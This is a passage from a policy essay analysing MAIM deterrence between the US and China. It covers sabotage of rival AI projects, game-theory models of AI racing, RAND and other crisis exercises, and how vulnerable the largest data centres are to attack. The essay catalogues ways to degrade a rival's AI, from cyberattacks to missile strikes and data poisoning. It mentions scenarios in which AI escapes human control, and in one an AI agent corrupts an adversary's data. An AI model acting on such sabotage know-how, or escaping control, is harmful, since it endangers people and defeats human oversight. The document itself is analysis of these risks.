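A state that starts with the mildest measures can learn whether they are enough, and it gives its rival a chance to stop before the damage is serious. Delaney's list includes the assassination of leading AI researchers and, at the most extreme, nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continent. He thinks China is far less likely to use the extreme measures than the mild ones.

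Hendrycks and colleagues set several conditions for keeping such a standoff stable. Each side should know what would provoke the other and how the other would respond, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Governments should build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should not harden these sites against attack by a major power, because a rival can deter a project only if it can attack it. Inspections should help each side distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot.

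The condition on hardening still allows some security. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about the paper, Hendrycks calls for prioritizing security that can stop terrorists over security that can stop superpowers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but that more stable versions would include verification and enforcement.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

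The name invites a comparison with MAD, but the two work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat puts at risk | The attacker's cities, armed forces and economy | The rival's AI project, and other assets only at the top of the ladder |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
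| Whether a state can repeat it | Hardly, since one full exchange would ruin both sides | Yes, though the target can also rebuild and improve its defences |
| What the victim has left | Whatever nuclear forces survived | Nearly all its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons |

Unlike MAD, which is deterrence by punishment, MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, meaning that the racing state should hold back because its project would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also expect less of it than MAD has delivered, because it only has to last for some years, until governments can move to a verifiable system.

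Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and find that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. Under MAD, a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate, and they would almost certainly get through. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves. Finally, both sides understand all of this.

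Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so the state threatening sabotage need not be able to absorb an attack first. It also does not depend on attribution, because a government that expects its project to be wrecked has reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it. They are right on both points. Wildeford and Delaney's worry about untraceable AI attacks, for example, is about AI used as a weapon, not the attacks on AI projects that MAIM involves.

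The other five differences remain, and the last row of the table adds one that is worse for MAIM. A country that has lost a data centre can still launch all its missiles. Under MAD, fear of nuclear retaliation discourages anyone from striking first. The state that enforces MAIM has to strike first, so it is the one that has to fear retaliation. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja call their comparison with MAD a teaching aid and say that the case for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. That is a fair defence, but it means that the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work.

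### Can anyone draw a red line?

MIRI draws on deterrence research to set out seven conditions for success. Three concern the red line: a state must not be able to do what is forbidden without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both must understand it. Two concern the threat, which the state making it must have both the capability and the will to carry out. The threatened harm must also outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target must respond to incentives.

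Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research. MIRI objects that AI progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, a problem strategists call salami slicing. A model trained to write better software will usually be better at AI research too, and changes developers make after training can add abilities they did not foresee. By the time AI systems are doing all the research, there might be very little time left to respond.

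Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but the American power grid has never been taken down. Delaney adds that NATO has never specified what a Russian jet must do before someone shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if incursions always went unpunished. As for time, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, not days or weeks, to produce superintelligence.

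The reply refutes the claim that deterrence always needs a precise line, but it is less convincing for AI. A government can refrain from sending a jet into foreign airspace or attacking a power grid, whereas AI companies approach a recursion through their ordinary business. METR's estimate suggests that AI had already roughly doubled the pace of improvement at one of them while people still directed the work. The word "fully" also leaves a large loophole. A company could let AI do nearly all the research, keep a few employees to approve each step, and claim that it had not crossed the line.

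MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor this more easily and would have years instead of weeks to respond to a violation. But countries would have less reason to accept such a line, because it would forbid much of what they want from AI, including uses that threaten nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence, but expect to need inspections to enforce them.

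### Would a rival see the danger in time?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold identifies four difficulties in monitoring a rival's AI progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm is harder to see and can matter as much, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when its cheap R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025. Progress may come in bursts that outpace intelligence agencies. The work is spread over many companies, including at least a dozen in the United States. Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis, particularly since an agency that monitors a rival's research can also steal it.

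Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that their country had lost its monopoly until they saw further evidence. The first superintelligence will leave no such particles to collect, and officials may take even longer to agree that it exists.

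Most alarms could be false if the activity they are meant to detect is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun fully autonomous AI research. An intelligence agency would detect the research 90% of the time if it had begun, but would also raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it had not. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%, so about two in three alarms would be false. If the agency already had good reason to put the chance at 50%, the same alarm would be right nine times in ten.

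Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for communication and inspection would reduce the danger.

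This is partly right, since governments would fear each other's AI even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. But a false alarm is more dangerous when both governments have prepared attacks and promised to use them. The plan for inspections is also circular, as MIRI points out. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs some way to see what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to respond. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival lets inspectors in. MIRI considers that unprecedented, and governments would have good reason to resist it as blackmail.

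Arnold's spiral is less dangerous than its nuclear equivalent. In a nuclear crisis, a state that strikes first may destroy weapons that would otherwise hit it. Sabotaging a rival's data centre does not disable the rival's hackers or missiles, so it gives little protection against sabotage in return. An unsure government could therefore often wait safely, unless it thought the rival was only weeks from a decisive advantage.

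### What if sabotage fails or only causes a delay?

Developers monitor training closely and save copies of their models as they go, so they could notice sabotage and return to an earlier copy. Attacks on hardware would probably miss much of it. MIRI concludes that sabotage would slow an AI project without stopping it, and reports that this is usually what happens in the crisis exercises it has followed. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

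The threat of sabotage might not deter a state even if the sabotage would succeed. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead with the project.

Suppose dominance is worth 10 to the leader, and racing costs it 1 more than holding back. If rivals disable the project, the leader gets nothing in return. Racing is worthwhile as long as 10 times the chance of escaping sabotage exceeds 1, so sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. If dominance were worth 100, sabotage would have to succeed more than 99% of the time. Punishment lowers the success rate required. If the leader also lost 5 when sabotage succeeded, perhaps because its rivals attacked its power stations as well, a success rate above 60% would deter it in the first case. This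 is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from threats against AI projects towards threats against the whole country, which are much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a rival from racing. The rival would have to divert money from research to defences. Since the threats would focus on the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, it might choose safer ones. And if it ignored every warning, others would at least know how determined it was.

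These benefits are real, but they do not make step 6 of the argument sound, because a world in which states race more slowly and carefully under constant sabotage is very different from one in which nobody races. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in practice no state would race whatever the consequences if it expected the response they describe, but that assumes the response would work.

Their case is stronger if a delay would let the laggard catch up. Suppose the laggard is seven months behind when the leader is about to automate its research. A six-month halt would leave the laggard only one month from the same point. The leader could then resume work, but it would have gained very little from its lead. Delaney suggests that partial sabotage could also work if China inserted hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, because the American armed forces might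 then be afraid to use it. Such a bluff might achieve more than destroying a few buildings, at much less risk.

Sabotage also has to come in time. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. A state threatened with sabotage might therefore race faster and more secretly, especially in the final months before superintelligence, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues want.

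### Would sabotage lead to war?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of retaliation could deter a state from sabotaging its rival's AI. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering an attack on American data centres would have to take that possibility seriously, and might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Delaney notes elsewhere that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so an attack may do more harm, and seem more hostile, than the attacker intended.

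Hendrycks and Khoja use the American threat of nuclear retaliation to show that vague red lines can work. This example creates a difficulty for them, because the same threat would help protect American AI projects from sabotage. If it is credible enough to protect the power grid, it may also be credible enough to deter an attack on a large data centre and the power stations that supply it.

MAIM's proponents mainly answer the worry about escalation by arguing that the danger comes from superintelligence, and that a ladder of agreed steps makes it more manageable. They argue that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it had no limited means of slowing its rivals. The ladder would probably help on its lower rungs, since states already spy on and hack each other without going to war, and a corrupted training run may look like an ordinary technical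 failure.

It helps much less higher up, where the attacks are more likely to stop a project. In the earlier bargaining example, a 1% risk of nuclear war was enough to deter a strike that would have gained the laggard only two years. A covert cyberattack might carry less risk but delay the project by only weeks. A missile attack might achieve more, but at a risk that few governments would accept unless they believed their survival was at stake. It is therefore difficult to make the threat that Hendrycks and Khoja describe both believable and powerful.

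The threat itself could also be a provocation. Rehman and colleagues call it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the aggressor is the state that tries to dominate everyone else. They have a reasonable moral case if a government really is bidding for dominance. But a government developing AI for its economy or its own defence would not see itself as the aggressor, and neither would its voters. If foreign hackers destroyed an American company's data centre, Washington would probably base its response on its own view of who started it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to shift in favour of sabotage, but victims as well as attackers would have to accept the new norms before the first serious attack.

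Political pressure could push Washington either way. Delaney expects it to back down, partly because the American public has little interest in dominating China and a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war. But he and Wildeford also recognise that a president who gave in to Chinese threats would look weak. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might dismiss a serious one as a bluff and discover their mistake only after an attack.

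### Why would the leader stay vulnerable?

MAIM requires the leader to leave its most valuable projects open to attack by its main rival. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative: the United States could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres, and conceal how far its AI had advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreements.

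Hendrycks and Khoja think hardening would be slow and expensive enough to hurt a racing state's chances, and would also reveal its intentions. If a government fortified its AI projects while rejecting inspections and negotiations, they write, others could "justifiably consider sober next steps". A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre while it was still being built.

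The argument about cost has some force, at least while frontier AI needs enormous data centres. The argument about intentions is weak, because a company has many innocent reasons to protect its computers, such as preventing theft, extortion and terrorism. A government that wants to avoid war may also prefer protected data centres, because its rival would then have less opportunity to attack in a crisis. Hendrycks's distinction between security against terrorists and security against superpowers would help, but measures such as vetting employees and isolating networks protect against both.

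Hardening could also start the war it was meant to prevent. If a laggard saw that the leader's projects would be too well protected to sabotage in two years, it would have an incentive to attack before then. This is the commitment problem again, because the laggard is about to lose its ability to sabotage. An agreement not to harden would remove the deadline, provided that both sides could verify compliance. Without a verifiable agreement, a leader that chose not to harden would have to trust that its restraint would not simply make an attack easier.

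The vulnerability may not be mutual. Arnold thinks China can probably spy on American AI companies more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because security at Western companies is lax and China has far fewer limits on domestic surveillance. If so, MAIM would constrain the United States more than China, and American leaders would be reluctant to accept it. Yet weak security also has a stabilising effect, because China is less likely to fall so far behind that it feels compelled to attack if it can steal the best American models. Delaney cautions, however, that with fewer chips China might be unable to compete even with a stolen model. Delaney also suggests that a supporter of MAIM might want AI companies to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects and sabotage them more effectively by cyberattack, which would make missile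 strikes less likely.

### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite arrangement, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign AI closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, and prepare society for disruption by criminals, terrorists or AI systems that escape control. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience.

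Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree about hardening largely because they expect different futures. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that discoveries will take years to turn into weapons or products. No country would then suddenly gain control over the rest. In such a world, MAIM would add the danger of sabotage to a race that would not have let any country dominate the others, and hardened data centres would make everyone safer.

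If progress is fast and the leader gains a decisive advantage, making data centres resilient to attack would not protect the laggard from the leader's new weapons. It may even take away the laggard's last means of slowing the leader, which would strengthen the case for attacking early. At that point, neither side could put much trust in a promise not to attack. Mazarr admits that promises alone could not overcome the lack of trust between the two countries, and that a single dramatic threshold could change his assessment.

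*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes a later version of MAIM in which an international organisation that controls computing power shares enforcement with its member states. That might make sabotage look less like one rival's bid for advantage. But the United States and China would first have to agree to put their most valuable computers under international control, and that agreement would itself solve much of the problem MAIM was meant to address.

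## Game models, crisis exercises and written scenarios

A government's best choice in an AI race depends on what it expects its rival to do. Game theorists study such choices with simplified models, in which each player's payoff depends on what everyone does. Crisis exercises put people in leaders' roles, and written scenarios follow one imagined course of events in detail.

### When do two countries race?

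*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose once how fast to develop AGI, without knowing the other's choice. A country can work at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger, including misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x.

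The table shows country 1's expected payoff, first as a formula and then for an example where A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. Country 2's payoffs are symmetric.

| What the countries do | Payoff to country 1 | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Only country 1 accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Only country 2 accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |
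| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

If c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever country 2 does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if country 2 stays at baseline, and 5 instead of 3 if country 2 accelerates. The same is true for country 2, so both accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both stayed at baseline.

If c is 3, accelerating alone brings only 5, so a country that expects its rival to stay at baseline will do the same. Both staying at baseline and both accelerating are now equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone. The countries have to coordinate on the better one.

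Restraint becomes stable when the danger, c, exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains by accelerating before it counts the danger. In the example this is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Governments would therefore have more reason to go slowly if they thought AGI more dangerous, if accelerating improved their chances less, or if coming second were less bad. If the winner guaranteed the other country access to its AI, so that second place was worth 7 instead of 2, accelerating would gain only 0.75, and a danger of 1 would be enough to make restraint stable.

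Fear of AGI does not end the race by itself. Once country 2 accelerates, country 1 faces the danger anyway, so it will accelerate too, however large c is. With c at 3, country 1 should go slowly only if it is more than two-thirds sure that country 2 will also go slowly. With c at 20, 10% would be enough. Abraham and colleagues conclude that for restraint to work, the United States and China need some way to verify each other's commitments. Their model also assumes that both governments consider the danger equally large. If the United States put c at 1 and China put it at 3, the United States would accelerate, and China would expect this and accelerate too.

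The model is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats two reckless projects as no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. If the second project added more than 2 to the danger in the example, a country might hold back even while its rival raced.

In a longer version of the game, the countries develop AI over many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Until it does, they earn ordinary returns from better AI. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when:

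((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns per round when both go slowly, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With c at 1, the part in square brackets is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, going slowly has to earn about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone, and if the chance is 50%, 1 more. Restraint therefore becomes much harder as AGI comes closer.

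With c at 3, the part in brackets is −1, so the effect reverses. At a 10% chance per round, restraint holds as long as the extra gain from accelerating alone is no more than 0.11 per round, and at 50% it holds up to a gain of 1. News that an intelligence explosion is near would thus encourage racing between governments that think coming first is worth the danger, but strengthen restraint between governments that don't. Nobody can measure A, B or c, so the model shows which beliefs matter but not how likely a race is.

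### From racing to sabotage

The countries in this model cannot attack each other, and conflict appears only as part of the loss they share. To add the option of attacking, suppose country 1 has too few chips to keep up and has only a 25% chance of being first, but could raise that to 50% by sabotaging its rival. The sabotage is worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, so country 1 will attack only if it expects to lose less than 2 from retaliation and other consequences. If it believes that second place means permanent subordination, worth −30 instead of 2, the same sabotage is worth 10.

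Fear of AGI can also be a reason to attack. If the sabotage forced country 2 back to the baseline pace, then with c at 3, country 1's payoff would rise from 1 to 6, because it would have a better chance of being first and would also escape the danger. A belief that AGI is very dangerous therefore helps two governments cooperate if each trusts the other to slow down, but it gives one a stronger motive for sabotage if the other refuses.

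Root, also writing for RAND, models a game in which sabotage is one of the moves. In the simplest version, the United States and China each choose once. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each of these increases the pressure to compete and makes the situation less stable. Only the dangers that both countries share have the opposite effect.

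Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about the effect of repeated interaction. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever if the other cheats, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and that mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual racing. But the threat works only if there will be a later round in which to carry it out. A wonder weapon or a successful first strike might leave the victim unable to punish anyone, so repetition does little to sustain restraint if countries expect either.

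In the simplest version of Root's game, sabotage is always the better choice, so the game does not help with MIRI's question of why nobody has seen any. Some sabotage may be secret, but a likelier explanation is that governments also care about things left out of a single round of cooperation or sabotage, such as trade, the risk of escalation, and doubt about whether an attack would work.

### Crisis exercises at RAND

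RAND uses its game Breakwater to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how beliefs about the pace of progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). Its researchers consider preventive attacks meant to protect a lead as well as those meant to stop a rival from reaching AGI first. RAND describes what it learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

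RAND has also run a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Rich Girven of RAND says their aim is preparedness rather than prediction. He reports 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per session. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. They discuss courses of action that the organisers give them, according to *Infinite Potential*, an account by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues of a scenario about a robot insurgency.

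Cyber Surprise is the scenario closest to a preventive attack. RAND ran it six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, as described in the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair weaknesses in software. As the system comes online, the United States starts losing its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points towards Beijing, but an AI outside its operators' control or a third party might be responsible.

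Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures. Some wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others raised the idea of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought this could justify the risk of retaliation.

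This is an example of the commitment problem, with the United States as the laggard. The players knew little about what the Chinese system could do, or how far comparable American models had progressed. In the bargaining model, a government with such doubts holds back when war would do it great harm. These players favoured risky action anyway, which suggests that they expected sabotage to harm the United States much less than war would. Their interest in acquiring LING MAO also makes sense, because a copy could help the United States catch up.

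The exercise is weaker evidence about whether a government would strike first. The cyberattacks in the scenario had already damaged the American economy, so players may have wanted to retaliate or defend the country as much as to prevent a future threat. Access to Chinese networks was also disappearing, which could easily lead players to argue for using it before it was gone. Every player was an American official, so no Chinese team could respond to the sabotage and show the others what harm it might bring.

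Six sessions would also be too few to estimate how often leaders would choose sabotage, even if the sessions were a fair sample of real crises. If three of the six groups had chosen it, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12% to 88%.

In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a major advantage urged a more aggressive response. This fits the formal models, in which the gap between first and second place drives both racing and sabotage. But the players already held these beliefs before the game, and people who are hawkish about China may also be quicker to believe in a first-mover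 advantage. RAND could separate the effects of hawkishness and belief in a first-mover advantage by giving otherwise similar groups different intelligence about how long a lead would last.

In a third scenario, used in the Societal Warfare games that RAND ran seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, China exploits American anger about AI and job losses and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The designers scripted these attacks, so they are not evidence of whether China would carry them out. The players' reactions are more informative. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the games found that players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack quickly enough to respond. A state that sabotaged a data centre during domestic unrest might therefore escape retaliation, at least for a while. The same confusion could lead a government to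 blame a foreign rival for something its own citizens had done.

### Intelligence Rising

Some exercises include players on the other side. Intelligence Rising typically has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China as well as technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the developers' finding that governments which see themselves as falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The developers also say that this concern has grown over time. This is some of the most direct evidence that players who are behind see an attack as a serious option. However, "sometimes" does not establish how often this happens, and the growing concern might reflect changes in the players or the news as well as in the underlying danger.

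TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. In the game's 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. By 2027, human-level AI was within reach, but no team spent anything on safety research that turn. Eventually one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone.

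The Paris game ended in an accident, with no attack on a rival's AI project, but it shows how a measure short of sabotage could bring two nuclear powers close to war. The laggard may see a chip embargo as an attempt to make its inferiority permanent, even if the leader sees it as ordinary trade policy. However, the moderator, not the Chinese team, judged that the embargo increased the danger of invasion. If the moderator had thought it would make China more cautious, the game would have been calmer.

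The designers' views also strongly influenced the ending. TIME reports that the researchers behind the game believe very powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years and is highly likely to be dangerous, and that they built this view into the rules. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the session, told players that an AI catastrophe was inevitable under the conditions they had created. He hopes players leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things can go wrong. That is a reasonable aim for teaching, but a game designed to convey urgency is a poor test of whether urgency is justified.

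Governments have nevertheless used similar methods. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started a planning process for AGI in 2022. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out possible American and Chinese moves. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended. The exercises may have made officials more careful by showing them the risk of escalation, but may also have made sabotage seem like a normal option, particularly if the people playing China did not retaliate as strongly as Beijing would.

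### A written scenario

Scenario writers have to decide what every government does, so they can follow a crisis for much longer than a two-hour exercise can. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a story about a race to superintelligence between an American company and a Chinese one.

In the story, Chinese spies steal the weights of the American company's best model in February 2027. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run a copy. The American president authorises cyberattacks in retaliation to sabotage the Chinese company, but they do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its computing power into a closely guarded zone and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan. By August, AI is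 doing much of the AI research, and American defence officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack.

In this scenario, the laggard prefers to steal, and the leader is the first to attempt sabotage. The leader's president wants to retaliate for the loss of a valuable secret, which is a more ordinary motive than fear of an irreversible shift in power. Theft could therefore start a cycle of sabotage even if neither government had planned a preventive attack. The players in Cyber Surprise also considered acquiring the rival's model, but this is only weak confirmation, because people who write scenarios and people who take part in AI exercises often read the same work and share the same assumptions.

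The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started again many times until they had a version they found plausible. This is a good way to find gaps in an argument, but a chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the previous ones, has only about an 11% chance of happening. The authors also wrote a second, more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

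The story also depends on the technical assumption that isolating computers inside a guarded zone would protect them from American hackers. If the cyberattacks had set the Chinese company back by a year, the United States would have had less reason to keep racing, and China would have had to accept the loss or retaliate against American data centres.

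## How vulnerable AI projects are to attack

An attack on an AI project is worth its risks only if it delays the project long enough to matter. The delay depends on what the attack destroys and how quickly the owner can replace it.

### What a frontier project depends on

A company that trains the most advanced models needs specialised chips, a steady supply of new ones, electricity, cooling equipment, the weights of its existing models, and skilled staff. A rival could find and destroy some of these much more easily than others. The replacement times below are rough.

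| Dependency | Concentrated? | Visible from outside? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in data centres | Yes, much of the capacity is at a few dozen sites | The buildings are, the chips are not | Months, if factories can supply them |
| Power and cooling | Yes, at the same sites | Yes | Weeks to many months |
| Model weights | No, a company can keep many copies | No | Almost none if a copy survives |
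| Key staff | Yes, at a handful of companies | Partly | Years |
| Advanced chip factories | Yes, about ten plants | Yes | Years |

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a 2026 forum post, models strikes on computing power. It estimates that destroying the plants that make the most advanced chips, and those that package them for AI, would remove more than 90% of new computing power for years. The most important of these plants belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which mainly supplies American companies.

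Model weights are the hardest part of an AI project to destroy. A copy of a frontier model fits on ordinary storage drives, so the model can survive the destruction of the data centre that trained it. Stealing the weights is much easier, but it strengthens the thief without slowing the owner. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged security at the leading American laboratories to be far below what is needed to stop a determined foreign government, partly because such a government could put pressure on employees. It also warned that Chinese components in American data centres might contain hidden means of sabotage, and that avoiding this risk would involve hard trade-offs.

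### The largest sites

Epoch AI estimates the power available to each site's computers and the site's computing capacity, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. In late November 2026 the five sites with the most power were all American. The last row adds a large Chinese site from Epoch's page *Huawei Horinger* (2026) for comparison.

| Site | Chip owner | Power (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
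|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

The five American sites have 28% of the power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates for individual sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

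Sites are becoming larger. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. OpenAI has leased a planned 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). That is about half the present capacity of all 99 sites together, including their cooling.

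Nobody can hide buildings of this size. Epoch finds them with satellite images, permits and company announcements, and often infers their power from the cooling equipment outside. The users can be harder to identify. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* describes a 16-building, 921-megawatt campus near Richmond, Virginia, that had gone largely unnoticed. The landlord does not name its tenants, but Cleanview identified Meta and Microsoft by reading 774 local permits. A foreign government could do the same, but permits would not show which building, if any, was running automated AI research.

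### How one state could degrade another's AI

How long an attack would delay an AI project depends on the kind of attack. Corrupting a training run could waste the time spent on it. Disrupting power or cooling might stop work for days, or for months if it ruined equipment that is hard to replace. A missile strike could destroy the project's chips. Destroying a chip factory would do little harm at first but would reduce the supply of chips for years.

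An attacker may be able to harm an AI project by corrupting its data, without destroying anything. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, an AI agent playing the attacker first disrupted American systems directly, then switched to corrupting the information that the Americans used to make decisions. The agent targeted military logistics, but an AI company also relies on data that it cannot check by hand. According to research cited in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, the size of the training data does not offer much protection.

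The most systematic account of these options is *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a model from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. It covers a single cabinet of AI servers and the electricity and water it uses, then a data centre, then a country's total computing power. In the model, as a country adds chips, it runs short of something else, such as electricity, and has to invest in more of it. Growth stalls until the new supply arrives.

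A rival can make these shortages worse by targeting chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. It can use force, cyberattacks, economic pressure, diplomacy or propaganda. For example, it could stir up local opposition to a new data centre and the power lines that would supply it. Each country in the model tries to increase its own resources and can try to reduce the other's. An attack therefore does the most damage when it hits whatever is already scarce, and destroying chips that are waiting for a power connection would achieve little.

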